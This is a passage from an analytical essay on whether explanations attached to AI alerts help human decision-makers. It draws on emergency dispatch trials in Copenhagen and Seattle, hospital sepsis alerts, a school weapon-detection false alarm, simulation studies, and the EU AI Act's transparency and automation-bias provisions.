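Carried to its limit, the worry about double counting becomes a theorem. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, consider an ideal decision-maker who sees all the inputs to a model, knows how they relate to the truth, and always picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Write R for the average payoff this person can achieve, X for the inputs, Ŷ for the model's prediction and Z for an explanation computed from the two. Then

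$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}.$$

The explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has the inputs and the prediction. The proof relies on a result from the 1950s by the statistician David Blackwell. If you can produce one signal from another without looking at the truth, the first can't support better decisions than the second. The decision-maker could compute the explanation themselves, so having it can't help. It can't hurt either, because they could ignore it. LIME deletes words at random, so two runs may differ, but the conclusion still holds because the deletions are unrelated to whether the patient is in cardiac arrest.

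Guo and colleagues point out that, by the same reasoning, the alert itself is worthless to someone who has all its inputs. No dispatcher is in that position. The theorem is useful because it narrows down how an explanation could help. An explanation of this kind contains no evidence about the emergency beyond what was in the data, so it can only help people who can't see all of the data or can't make full use of it.

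Guo and colleagues describe two such people. One takes in the inputs imprecisely, as a dispatcher does when listening to a panicked caller while typing an address. This person may find it easier to learn what the explanation implies than what the raw inputs imply. The other holds the right beliefs but acts on them unreliably, like a dispatcher who thinks a cardiac arrest is likely but still finishes the scripted questions.

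In the example of the slipped breathing sensor, the ideal reader would also already know which readings the model had received, but a nurse who hasn't looked at the monitor can learn from the SHAP chart which one to check. The nurse can then count the patient's breaths, which gives evidence the model never had.

Guo and colleagues propose a way to test whether an explanation could help. They first compare the ideal decision-maker's payoff with all the information to the payoff from a single fixed action. The difference is the most that better use of the information could add. They then work out how much of that difference people already achieve unaided, and the remainder is the room for improvement. They recommend calculating this before running an experiment to measure how much of it an explanation recovers.

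They tested the first two steps on chest X-rays, for a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A needed biopsy scored 1, a needless one 0, and no biopsy 0.5. Full use of the information raised the average score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score from always making the same choice. LIME and SHAP explanations on their own provided less of that gain than examples of similar past cases, and both kinds fell well short of the full gain. The "human" decisions came from a rule applied to radiology reports, so the results are weak evidence of how real doctors would perform. They do suggest that nobody could make good biopsy decisions from the explanations without also reading the X-ray.

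The method also explains the seemingly conflicting results of two earlier experiments. In one, heat maps raised people's accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews by 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and the effects of several kinds of explanation ranged from a 2-point loss in accuracy to a 1-point gain. People are bad at spotting fake reviews, so they had plenty of room to improve. They can already tell whether a review is positive, and the explanations contained almost no information they hadn't used.

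An emergency service would need to find out what dispatchers miss before deciding what to highlight. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) proposes measuring which information people fail to use, both across all cases and in individual ones, and designing explanations around it. If dispatchers almost always notice the word "collapsed" but often overlook a description of gasping, highlighting "collapsed" wastes screen space, however much that word affected the model's score.

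### Explanations as a sign of competence

A rival account holds that explanations influence people mainly by being present. People who can give reasons usually know what they are talking about, and users may assume the same of software. In the hotel review experiment, highlighting randomly chosen words still raised accuracy by 7 points, and the margins of error for random and genuine highlights overlapped. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, cite similar evidence that people trusted placebo explanations about as much as real ones.

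Afroogh and colleagues suggest several reasons why this might happen. Developers describe attributions as "reasons" and "decision factors", which invites users to imagine human reasoning behind a statistical calculation. A saliency map shows where the model's evidence lies but not how that evidence was used, and users tend to assume that the model relied on whatever they would have relied on. So a highlighted optic disc reassures an eye doctor even when the network has only measured the disc's size.

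On the Bayesian view, it is a mistake to trust an alert more because it comes with an explanation. If every alert has one, true and false alerts are equally likely to be explained, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and belief should stay at 17.8%. It is more reasonable to infer that a company able to build explanations can probably also build a good detector. That would be a reason to trust the whole system more, but not to believe the alert about the man in the kitchen over the one before it. A service that has measured how often its alerts are true also has no need to guess the system's quality from its explanations.

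If explanations help people with limited capacity to process information, then genuine explanations should work better than random ones, and sensitivity (d′) should rise. If explanations instead work by making the system look competent, their content should hardly matter, and the main effect should be a fall in the criterion (c). Both accounts could be partly right, and the same display might have one effect on an experienced dispatcher and the other on a new recruit.

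A gain in accuracy can't show whether an explanation should change trust, because the random highlights may have helped only by making people defer to an AI that was right more often than they were.

### Whether to require explanations

Much of the debate about whether AI systems must provide explanations comes from medicine, where emergency calls are a standard case. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) sets out the main arguments for requiring them. A person who gets an output without an explanation can only accept or reject it, which leaves little room for professional judgment. It also seems unfair to hold that person liable for harm from a recommendation they had no way to examine. Explanations can expose errors and biases in a model, and patients need them to understand or contest decisions about their care.

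The argument that explanations help catch errors is strongest for developers. LIME showed that a classifier had learned to recognize atheists by the word "Posting". Even severe critics of explanations accept this use, which Afroogh and colleagues call legitimate and valuable. But developers look for patterns across thousands of cases and can take weeks, so their success with explanations doesn't show that a heat map will help a dispatcher with a single call.

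The argument from liability is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the explanation would have let the user spot the mistake. With a 90/80 explanation, a dispatcher who acts on a false alert may take more of the blame because they saw convincing reasons for it, even though those reasons looked as good as they would have for a true alert.

Opponents of requiring explanations would rather see thorough testing. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that existing explanation methods are unlikely to deliver trust, transparency or protection from bias in decisions about individual patients, and that rigorous validation is a more direct route to these goals. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* points out that many of the AI medical devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration are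 black boxes, meaning that nobody can follow how they get from input to output. Requiring explanations for such devices would in practice mean requiring after-the-fact explanations, such as those LIME produces.

Afroogh and colleagues, a group that includes Ghassemi, go further and call for researchers to stop trying to explain black-box models to end users. They argue that a faithful explanation is too complex for users to follow, while a simple one leaves out so much that it misleads. Simplified explanations, they add, tend to be least accurate near the model's decision boundary, where a slightly different input could have changed the output and users would most want help. They want qualified experts to test and certify systems instead. They compare this to the painkiller acetaminophen, which doctors have prescribed for decades on the strength of clinical trials, without fully understanding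 how it works.

The dilemma seems overstated to me, because an explanation can be useful without being complete. The breathing-rate bar on the nurse's chart leaves out nearly everything about the model, but it still shows the one reading worth checking.

The acetaminophen analogy is also imperfect. Once a trial shows that the drug does more good than harm when given to everyone with a certain complaint, a doctor can give it to all of them. But a dispatcher who knows from a trial that 17.8% of an alert system's warnings are true still has to decide about each warning. Validation provides the starting probability for Bayes' rule, but it can't distinguish one alert from another.

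Defenders of validation can reasonably reply that the dispatcher could get the missing information from the caller. In Copenhagen, the protocol after a cardiac arrest alert is to ask again whether the patient is conscious and breathing. The caller's answer is new evidence, and it would be just as useful if the screen showed no reasons for the alert.

In *To explain or not to explain?*, Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) give supporters of explanations a stronger reply. They point out that a system has to be used before anyone can validate it in practice. If dispatchers don't trust it during the trial, they will ignore it and the trial will find no benefit, so a service that waits for proof before trusting the system may never get it. Amann and colleagues think something like this happened in Copenhagen, where the software recognized more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, but dispatchers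 who received its alerts did no better than those who didn't.

It isn't clear that explanations would have led the Copenhagen dispatchers to act on the alerts. The system also raised many false alarms, which is reason enough to ignore it, and Hildt notes that no empirical study has examined why the dispatchers didn't respond. Amann and colleagues themselves suggest another remedy, a course that teaches dispatchers how the system works, what its measured performance means and how to handle its alerts. That could build trust before a trial without showing dispatchers the reasons for each alert.

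### Why the answer depends on the setting

Amann and colleagues, who include two of the people behind the Copenhagen system, compared two possible futures for it. In the first, it stays a black box, and its developers would have to show that it works for every Danish dialect and accent, because dispatchers could not tell when it had misinterpreted someone's speech. In the second, the screen highlights the words that most influenced the alert. A dispatcher might then realize that a phrase they had dismissed was important, or that the alert was based on something irrelevant. The explanations would also need testing, and the more specialized methods would require the vendor's cooperation because the software is proprietary.

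They borrow a distinction from Germany's Data Ethics Commission between decisions that an algorithm informs and decisions that it drives, where the human has little real choice left. They argue that a dispatcher who disagrees with an unexplained alert can only obey or ignore it, so the system drives the decision even if the vendor calls it "decision support". With sound explanations, the dispatcher could use the alert like a second opinion from a colleague.

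The claim depends heavily on the word "sound". Amann and colleagues expect that dispatchers could quickly judge an alert's reliability from the highlighted keywords. They could with a 90/20 explanation. With a 90/80 one, dispatchers would feel they were weighing a second opinion while the algorithm influenced their decisions as much as before, which may be worse than a black box that everyone recognizes as one. The study didn't test the explained version on dispatchers, so it can't show which kind they would get. The follow-up questions also give dispatchers a third option besides obeying or ignoring the alert.

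Amann and colleagues say that if well-validated, intuitive explanations were available, there would be no valid argument against including them. They accept that such explanations are hard to produce for neural networks, and they oppose both a law requiring explanations and a ban on particular types of algorithm.

Hildt reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the emergency-call system with three other tools. One helps diagnose attention deficit disorder in adults by combining a learned model with rules drawn from clinical guidelines and a specialist. If the model and the rules disagree, or the rules detect signs of another condition, the tool refers the patient to a senior psychiatrist. Clinicians have the time and knowledge to check its reasons. Another tool predicts Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, and LIME marks the regions that influenced the prediction. LIME marked noticeably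 different regions for three networks with accuracies above 82%, which leaves a doctor with little to tell the patient. An emergency dispatcher would have to grasp an explanation almost instantly, so reasons that suit a psychiatric clinic might be useless in a call center.

Settings differ in important ways besides time pressure. A dispatcher can question the caller, but a forecaster reviewing a wildfire prediction for next week has no one to question. Doctors who deliver a diagnosis have to justify it to the patient, which dispatchers rarely have to do with their decisions. Hildt and Amann and colleagues are probably right that no general answer exists. To decide what to buy, a service would therefore need the two rates in Bayes' rule, measured on its own staff.

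### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, doesn't require an alert to come with a heat map or a list of factors. Apart from its bans, its strictest rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The European Emergency Number Association's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* explains that these include systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch first responders or set priorities for dispatch. A cardiac arrest alert on live calls seems to fit that description. A flood warning from river gauges involves no call, so it would probably have to qualify as high-risk on other grounds.

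Article 13 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the Act's term for the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

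Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that the second duty will achieve much. The duty falls mainly on the companies that provide the systems, and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this neglects system design and working conditions as causes of the bias. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. Awareness alone may also only make dispatchers more hesitant. A dispatcher who has been warned about over-reliance might accept fewer false alerts and fewer true ones, without getting better at telling them apart.

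The AI Act gives the right to an explanation to the person affected by a decision, not to the dispatcher. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, an organization must have taken the decision on the basis of a high-risk system's output, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organization for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A patient whose call got a low priority might use this right weeks later. An honest account of what the system flagged and what the dispatcher did next would be a better answer than a SHAP chart, but it wouldn't help the dispatcher during the call.

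Amendments in 2026 postponed many of these duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for emergency calls and the other listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

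Article 86 is in a different chapter, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the amendments did not change the dates of duties they didn't specifically address. The right to an explanation therefore formally applies already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027, so it is uncertain whether anyone could successfully invoke the right over an emergency call before then.

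## What emergency services and hospitals have seen with live alerts

In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) searched for studies of AI in medical dispatch published since January 2021 and found 18, only two of which were randomized trials. One was the Copenhagen cardiac arrest trial that ethicists have argued over. Both trials tested whether software helped dispatchers, but neither compared alerts with and without explanations. We therefore have a good deal of evidence from live services about how people respond to alerts, but very little about what explanations add.

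### The Copenhagen trial

Copenhagen's emergency medical service takes about 130,000 emergency calls a year. Its dispatchers are nurses and paramedics with six weeks of extra training. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial there in which software analyzed each call and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, a prominent message appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. The paper does not mention any reasons shown with the alert, such as highlighted words. Dispatchers could ignore the message, but if they heeded it, they had to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

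Between September 2018 and December 2019 the software processed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,847 of them. The researchers randomized 5,242 of the flagged calls. Dispatchers saw the alert in 2,581 of these, and in the other 2,661 the software recorded the alert but didn't show it. A dispatcher who saw no alert couldn't tell whether the software had flagged the call.

The team then checked the calls against Denmark's cardiac arrest registry and removed 4,588, most of them because the patient had not had a cardiac arrest. The rest included repeat calls about the same incident and calls in which someone had started CPR before phoning. That left 654 confirmed arrests.

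| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests analyzed | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognized | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 min | 1.70 min |
| Time from alert to recognition | 20 s | 22 s |
| Calls with CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

The difference in recognition could have been due to chance (P = .15), but the trial doesn't rule out an effect. A standard calculation from these counts gives a 95% range from about 2 percentage points worse to 7 points better with alerts. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a 10-point improvement, but dispatchers without alerts already recognized 90.5% of the arrests, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points. The control group may also have benefited from the software, because the same dispatchers worked in both groups and could have learned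 from alerts on earlier calls.

After an alert, dispatchers took an average of 20 seconds to recognize a cardiac arrest when they could see the alert and 22 seconds when it was hidden. They seem to have handled calls much as they would have without the software. If they had acted on every correct alert as it appeared, they would have recognized 22 more arrests in the alert group, and the rest about 20 seconds sooner. Dispatchers who saw alerts recognized 296 arrests but gave CPR instructions in only 206 calls, so failure to recognize an arrest was not the only obstacle to CPR.

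### The missing half of the result

The main analysis included only confirmed arrests, so every alert in it was correct. This meant it could detect under-reliance but not over-reliance. Across the whole alert group, 2,122 of the 2,581 alerts (82%) were false.

The trial did generate the data to measure over-reliance. Randomization also split the false alerts, into 2,122 that dispatchers saw and 2,161 that they didn't. If dispatchers sent a full cardiac arrest response more often when they saw the alert, the alerts were misleading them. Blomberg and colleagues report only a combined figure for the two groups. Dispatchers sent less than the full response in 1,519 of the 4,283 calls with false alerts, which implies that they sent the full response in the other 65%. Many of those patients presumably sounded gravely ill even though their hearts were beating.

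A modest difference in how the two groups responded to false alarms would have been enough to cancel the apparent benefit. Suppose dispatchers sent the full response to 65% of the false alarms when the alert was hidden and 71% when they could see it. If recognizing an arrest and sending a full response are treated as the same decision, which is only roughly right, the dispatchers' sensitivity (d′) would have been about 0.93 in both groups. The extra 2.6 points of recognition would then have come entirely from a greater readiness to act.

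Greater readiness to follow alerts might still have been worthwhile. Across both groups, following every alert would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests and added 1,519 full responses, or about 28 for each arrest. The number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens would have risen by 2.7%, or about three a day. A service that considers a missed arrest as bad as fifty needless dispatches could simply have told dispatchers to follow every alert, although they might have complied more willingly if they had understood the alerts.

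The trial can't show why dispatchers ignored correct alerts. Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers need confidence in the model. They say in hindsight that they should have given the dispatchers more education, and they call for a model with fewer false alarms. Explanations are another possible remedy, but nobody in the trial received any, so the result doesn't show whether they would have worked.

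Researchers could test the effect of explanations by showing them with a random half of the alerts. If explanations cut missed cardiac arrests from 7% to 3.5%, a trial would need roughly 640 confirmed arrests in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the rate of the Copenhagen trial, that would take more than two and a half years. Comparing responses to false alerts would be much faster, because a system like this produces more than four false alerts for every correct one.

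Explanations cannot help dispatchers with the cardiac arrests the software misses, because no alert appears in those calls. Over all the calls it processed, the software detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers, so it missed about one in seven. Lee and colleagues summarize a 2023 follow-up by Blomberg's team, which found that the missed arrests often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, callers who reported normal breathing, or language barriers.

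### How little else there is from dispatch centers

The other randomized trial, by Spangler and colleagues, covered less urgent patients at times when there weren't enough ambulances for everyone. According to Lee and colleagues, the right patient got priority in 68.3% of cases with the software's risk assessment and 62.5% without it. The difference was barely statistically significant (P = .047). The reviewers rated this trial as having a high risk of bias and had "some concerns" about the Copenhagen trial.

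Of the 16 remaining studies, 11 developed a model from old records, two looked back at how cardiac arrest software already in use had performed, and three used scenarios or simulated calls. None of the 11 tested its new model on independent data from elsewhere or checked its calibration, so a dispatcher who saw a figure such as "81%" on the screen would have little evidence that it was accurate. The review left out conference papers and preprints, where much AI research first appears, so it may have missed some trials.

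Lee and colleagues write that explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME "may support dispatcher trust and accountability", and they call for training and safeguards against automation bias. Both suggestions are reasonable, but neither is based on a live comparison. None of the results they report shows what dispatchers do when an alert comes with an explanation.

### Seattle's prompts

Seattle's fire department uses live prompts on a much larger scale than a trial, but with much less measurement. Its supplier is Corti, the Danish company whose software did well in early research on Danish emergency calls. The department signed a data-sharing agreement with Corti in 2019 and at first used the AI only to check completed calls. Live prompts began in December 2023, according to Beekman (2026) in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*. The software analyzes every 911 medical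 call, and when it classifies the problem as one a nurse could handle, it displays a message suggesting that the dispatcher transfer the caller to a nurse line in Texas.

Fire chief Harold Scoggins told a city council committee in September 2026 that the message depends on the caller's words, pace and tone (Beekman, *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*). Neither article mentions the screen showing reasons for the message. If the department added highlighted words, the highlighting would leave out pace and tone, and a dispatcher might wrongly conclude that the words alone had triggered the message.

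Over-reliance is also the more dangerous mistake in Seattle, whereas in Copenhagen it is under-reliance. A Copenhagen dispatcher who follows a false cardiac arrest alert sends an unneeded ambulance, but a Seattle dispatcher who follows a wrong prompt sends a seriously ill person to a nurse line. If the nurse then orders an ambulance, the city's usual time limits don't apply to it. Under-reliance in Seattle mostly leads to some unneeded ambulance trips.

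Michael Sayre, the department's medical director and one of the researchers who ran the Copenhagen trial, said in a 2024 Corti news release that real-time prompting had helped the department send "over 50 percent more referrals" to nurse lines. In May 2026, a department spokesperson corrected the increase to 32%. A Corti spokesperson said the increase was in line with the department's protocols.

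Neither figure shows that dispatchers got better at choosing whom to transfer, because transfers would also rise if the prompts just made them more willing to transfer any caller. There was also no control group, so other changes in the same period may explain part of the increase. Sayre had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers use the nurse line more consistently, but he reported in 2025 that this hadn't happened. He still said that the department had "validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to turn it on for more serious calls.

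The city can't tell which prompts were wrong without knowing what happened to the callers. Steen (2026), in *Gun violence "crisis" prompts Public Safety Committee to recommend $418,000 consultant*, reports that officials at a council briefing estimated that 9,000 calls had gone to the contractor, with no tracking afterward. Steen doesn't say how many of those calls followed a prompt. Council members asked for tracking data in the next contract. Without it, the city can't calculate how often dispatchers accept correct and incorrect prompts, with or without explanations.

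Critics have mostly objected to the secrecy. The department didn't tell callers that AI was listening, and it used the prompts for more than two years without a public review. Beekman reported in June that the department had no metrics to share on whether callers were better off. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said it wasn't clear whether the system was good or bad. The department replied that its approach had been conservative, that dispatchers have the final say, and that it doesn't penalize them for ignoring prompts. It also promised to be open about its later use of AI. The city has since published Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), which covers a separate Corti pilot that transcribes paramedics' conversations with patients.

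The department's point about final authority correctly identifies who is responsible for the decision, but the prompts can still influence it. They must have done so to produce the increase that the department's own medical director credited to them.

A city technology officer warned the department in 2019 that AI on medical calls could make bias worse, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). The warning came to light in November 2026. She had recommended ways to reduce the risk, including a plan to share details with the public, but little seems to have come of it. EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that the memo mentioned accents, disabilities and race, and that experts want the department to suspend the system until a public evaluation is complete. Amann and colleagues had a similar worry about Danish dialects and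 accents if the Copenhagen alerts stayed unexplained. Officials said in September that the University of Washington was evaluating the program, but they didn't immediately share details.

Much of this coverage mentions a lawsuit over the nurse line. Pamela Hogan, who was 71, called 911 in 2022, was transferred to the nurse line, and waited more than ten hours for an ambulance. Her estate sued the city and the ambulance contractor, American Medical Response, alleging that she died without receiving care. The contractor settled in the summer of 2026, which doesn't establish that the allegations were true. Hogan called more than a year before the live prompts began, so the case isn't evidence that a prompt contributed to her transfer.

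### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have more experience with live alerts, and some of their alerts show reasons. Many are for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that damages the body's organs. Early antibiotics improve the chance of survival, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, have many other causes.

Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues (2019), in *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System Designed to Predict Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock*, surveyed staff at a Philadelphia teaching hospital within six hours of each alert. The system raised 362 alerts over six weeks, and 180 nurses and 107 providers (doctors and others who can prescribe treatment) completed the survey. 30% of these nurses and 9% of these providers said the alert had changed the patient's management. Only 24% of the nurses and 13% of the providers had found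 anything new when they responded to the alert.

A provider who is already treating a patient for sepsis has no reason to change anything, however much they trust the alert, so the 9% isn't necessarily evidence of distrust. Nurses may have reported more changes because a change for them can be as small as checking vital signs more often. Only half of the nurses and fewer than a third of the providers replied, and their answers don't show whether the changes followed correct or false alerts. The survey also didn't compare alerts with and without reasons, so it can't show whether better explanations would have raised either number.

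The Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS) explains its alerts more fully. It shows clinicians the signs behind an alert and prompts them to confirm or dismiss the suspicion of sepsis. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) followed 590,736 patients at five hospitals and focused on 6,877 with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. Adjusted for how ill the patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a provider confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

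In a companion study, *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system and its effects on sepsis treatment timing* (2022), Henry, Adams and colleagues found that providers evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those. For patients with sepsis, confirmation within three hours was associated with a first antibiotic order about 1.85 hours sooner. In Copenhagen, by contrast, the alerts barely changed what dispatchers did. The on-screen reasons could explain the difference, since TREWS gave them and the Copenhagen system didn't.

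But the two services also differ in many other ways. A doctor has hours to respond to a sepsis alert and can examine the patient or order a blood test, while a dispatcher has seconds and must rely on what a frightened caller says. TREWS also prompted doctors to record a response, which may have drawn attention to alerts regardless of their content.

The comparison within TREWS has a different problem, because providers chose which alerts to confirm. They would confirm most readily when sepsis was already obvious, or when the ward was quiet enough to look at the screen. Either could lead to faster treatment even without the alert. Adams and colleagues could adjust for illness recorded in the data, but not for everything a doctor notices at the bedside or for how busy the doctor was.

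The TREWS studies don't show how much the reasons contributed, even if the alerts saved lives. Every clinician who opened an alert got the same kind of display, so the studies can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effects of the alert, the response form and the staff's training. A hospital could do this by hiding the reasons for a random half of its patients and comparing the two halves, including the patients who turned out not to have sepsis. The main results of both TREWS studies are for patients who had sepsis, so, as in Copenhagen, they don't measure over-reliance.

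### An alert that reviewers had already canceled

In October 2025, software at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a student's empty chip bag for a gun. The system, made by Omnilert, scans camera footage for weapons and sends people an image of each suspected weapon to check. Such an image is close to an ideal explanation for a gun alert, because a person can judge it without knowing anything about the model.

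According to the principal's letter to families, the school system's safety department reviewed the alert and canceled it after confirming that there was no weapon. But the principal, who reportedly hadn't realized the alert was canceled, contacted the school's resource officer, who called the local police. Officers arrived with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched the student.

Omnilert acknowledged the false alarm but said that the system had worked as intended because it had shown people the image for rapid verification. That describes the software fairly but doesn't excuse the failure of the wider process. The reviewers recognized that the alert was false, which is what an explanation is supposed to help people do. Armed police still came because the reviewers' decision didn't reach the person who was about to act. One incident can't show how often this happens, but it does show that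 checking whether reviewers judge alerts correctly isn't enough when someone else decides whether to send the police. A service would also need to record how often a canceled alert still leads to a response.

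## Simulated emergencies with responders and operators

In a simulation, researchers can decide in advance which of an AI's outputs are wrong and show explanations to only some participants. None of the live services did both. But simulations have involved few emergency workers, and several measured only how much people trusted the system.

### Police officers choosing where to patrol

The experiment closest to the question comes from *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues, 2025). In it, 12 retired Dutch police officers, aged 65 to 70, and 180 members of the public with no police experience used a mock predictive-policing system, which suggests where crime is likely so that police can patrol there. Serving officers were hesitant to join because of the debate around the EU AI Act. The system gives planning advice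 rather than live alerts, but users face the same choice of whether to act on it.

Participants had up to three minutes for each of eight rounds. In each round, they read investigation notes, such as a diary entry about how past offenders had escaped, and picked a hotspot on a map. The AI then suggested a hotspot, and they made a final choice. One group saw only the suggestion. The other groups also saw reasons for it as text, graphics or a "hybrid" of the two. The reasons included a confidence score, the percentage that each factor contributed and a similar past case.

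Nobody can know where a crime would have happened, so the researchers simply decided which answers were correct:

| Rounds | AI's suggestion | Investigation notes |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 5 | Right | Right |
| 2, 3 | Right | Wrong |
| 4, 7, 8 | Wrong | Right |
| 6 | Wrong | Wrong |

They used four measures of appropriate trust:

- how often participants followed right suggestions and rejected wrong ones
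- how often they chose the AI when they believed it was better at the task and it was at least as trustworthy as they were, or chose themselves in the reverse case
- how often they switched from their own first choice to the AI's
- how often their final choice matched the AI's

Like other measures of agreement, the last two can't distinguish warranted from inflated trust.

None of the four measures differed much between the officers' groups, but stated trust did. On a scale from −100 to +100, it averaged 61 with hybrid explanations and 41 in the other groups. The officers chose correctly in about four rounds out of eight, the same as if they had always followed the AI. They would have got five right by always following the notes, and seven by choosing perfectly between the AI and the notes.

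The 20-point rise in trust comes from very few people. If the officers were split evenly, each group had three, and the gap would have disappeared if one officer in the hybrid group had answered 60 points lower. Mehrotra and colleagues report no significance test for the gap. If their standard deviations describe differences between officers, its 95% range is about 8 to 31 points, so the rise may well be real.

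The officers' decisions are much weaker evidence. Three officers who each saw four wrong suggestions had only 12 chances to over-rely. If they accepted six of those suggestions, the true rate could be from 21% to 79%, even if we treat the 12 answers as independent. With so few decisions, a one-third reduction in over-reliance from an explanation could go undetected.

The public's results are more precise because each group had 45 people and therefore 180 responses to wrong suggestions. The same calculation gives a range of about 43% to 57%. Explanations had no detectable effect on the public's appropriate trust. Participants rated the hybrid and visual versions as more useful than no explanation. That analysis treated 1,440 ratings as independent although each person gave eight, which makes differences look more certain than they are, but it still found no detectable effect on stated trust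 (p = .479).

On average, members of the public chose correctly in about three rounds, fewer than if they had followed the AI every time. Whether the AI was right was the strongest predictor of whether they relied on it appropriately. People who mostly go along with an AI would produce this pattern, because their reliance counts as appropriate whenever the AI is right. Twelve members of the public said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the AI's answer because checking it was too much work. By contrast, half of the officers said they had reasoned for themselves before looking at the AI's recommendation.

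The design may also have given the explanations little chance to help. The researchers rated the AI's data on each location as good or poor, but the AI was right in two of the four rounds with good data and two of the four with poor data, so trusting it more when its data were good gave participants no advantage. The notes were a better guide. They were right in all four rounds where they described long experience of the area, and in one of the other four. A participant who followed the notes where they described long experience and the AI in the other rounds would have got six of the eight right. The experiment is therefore good evidence that explanations can fail to improve decisions when they have little to do with whether the AI is right, but weaker evidence against explanations that reveal actual mistakes.

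### Emergency staff and drone alerts

A Danish master's project in 2023 simulated five drones searching for a missing person. Of the eight participants, five worked for the Danish Emergency Management Agency, one worked for a drone company, and two were professional drone pilots. Each alert showed an aerial photograph with a red box around an object. In half of the sessions, the screen also showed the type of object, its colors and a confidence score. Participants could mark the object for colleagues to inspect, or ignore it. They had two and a half minutes to deal with either 15 or 35 alerts.

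The two students wrote the explanations by hand and decided in advance that 28 of the 100 objects deserved inspection, 36 didn't and 36 were ambiguous. Across all sessions, participants ignored 48% of the objects that deserved inspection and marked 8% of those that didn't. That gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.5 and a criterion (c) of about +0.7, so participants needed strong evidence before they acted. This may be because the instructions stressed that inspections took resources away from other tasks.

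Explanations didn't help participants and may have made misses more common. Participants ignored roughly 44% of the objects that deserved inspection with explanations and 23% without (p = .052). They also marked fewer irrelevant objects with explanations, about 5% compared with 9%. If these differences are real, explanations made people more likely to dismiss both relevant and irrelevant alerts. This lower trust would be no better for the missing person than inflated trust.

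But each type of session had its own set of photographs. Among the sessions with 15 alerts, the photographs shown with explanations had the lowest average resolution of any set, and those shown without explanations had the highest. Harder photographs could therefore account for the extra misses. To rule this out, the students would have had to show each photograph with an explanation to some participants and without one to others.

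Average response times with and without explanations differed by only 0.1 seconds, but with eight participants, the study could not rule out a larger difference. The 95% range runs from 0.9 seconds faster with explanations to 0.7 seconds slower, which is wide given that a typical answer took less than four seconds. All eight participants preferred the version with explanations, but a sample this small could be unanimous by chance even if only 63% of such operators preferred it.

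Some participants also seem to have misread the confidence score as the chance that the object was connected to the missing person. The score was the software's confidence that it had identified the type of object correctly, so a score of 97% for "clothing" did not indicate whose clothing it was. One participant reported trusting the score "quite a lot", and participants rated it the most useful part of the explanation.

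### Cyberattacks, mine gas and heavy rain

In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues on cyberattacks against drones, chatbot users gave up correct first judgments more often than dashboard users did when the AI was wrong. The two groups' trust ratings were almost the same (4.23 for the chatbot and 4.20 for the dashboard), so a service that compared the tools only by questionnaire would have missed this drawback. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's fluent summaries made advice easier to accept, while the dashboard's raw data may have encouraged people to inspect the evidence.

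The researchers had also chosen the alerts so that the software's confidence score was sometimes high when its answer was wrong, or low when its answer was right. This stopped participants from just following the score, but the results may not apply to a detector whose confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

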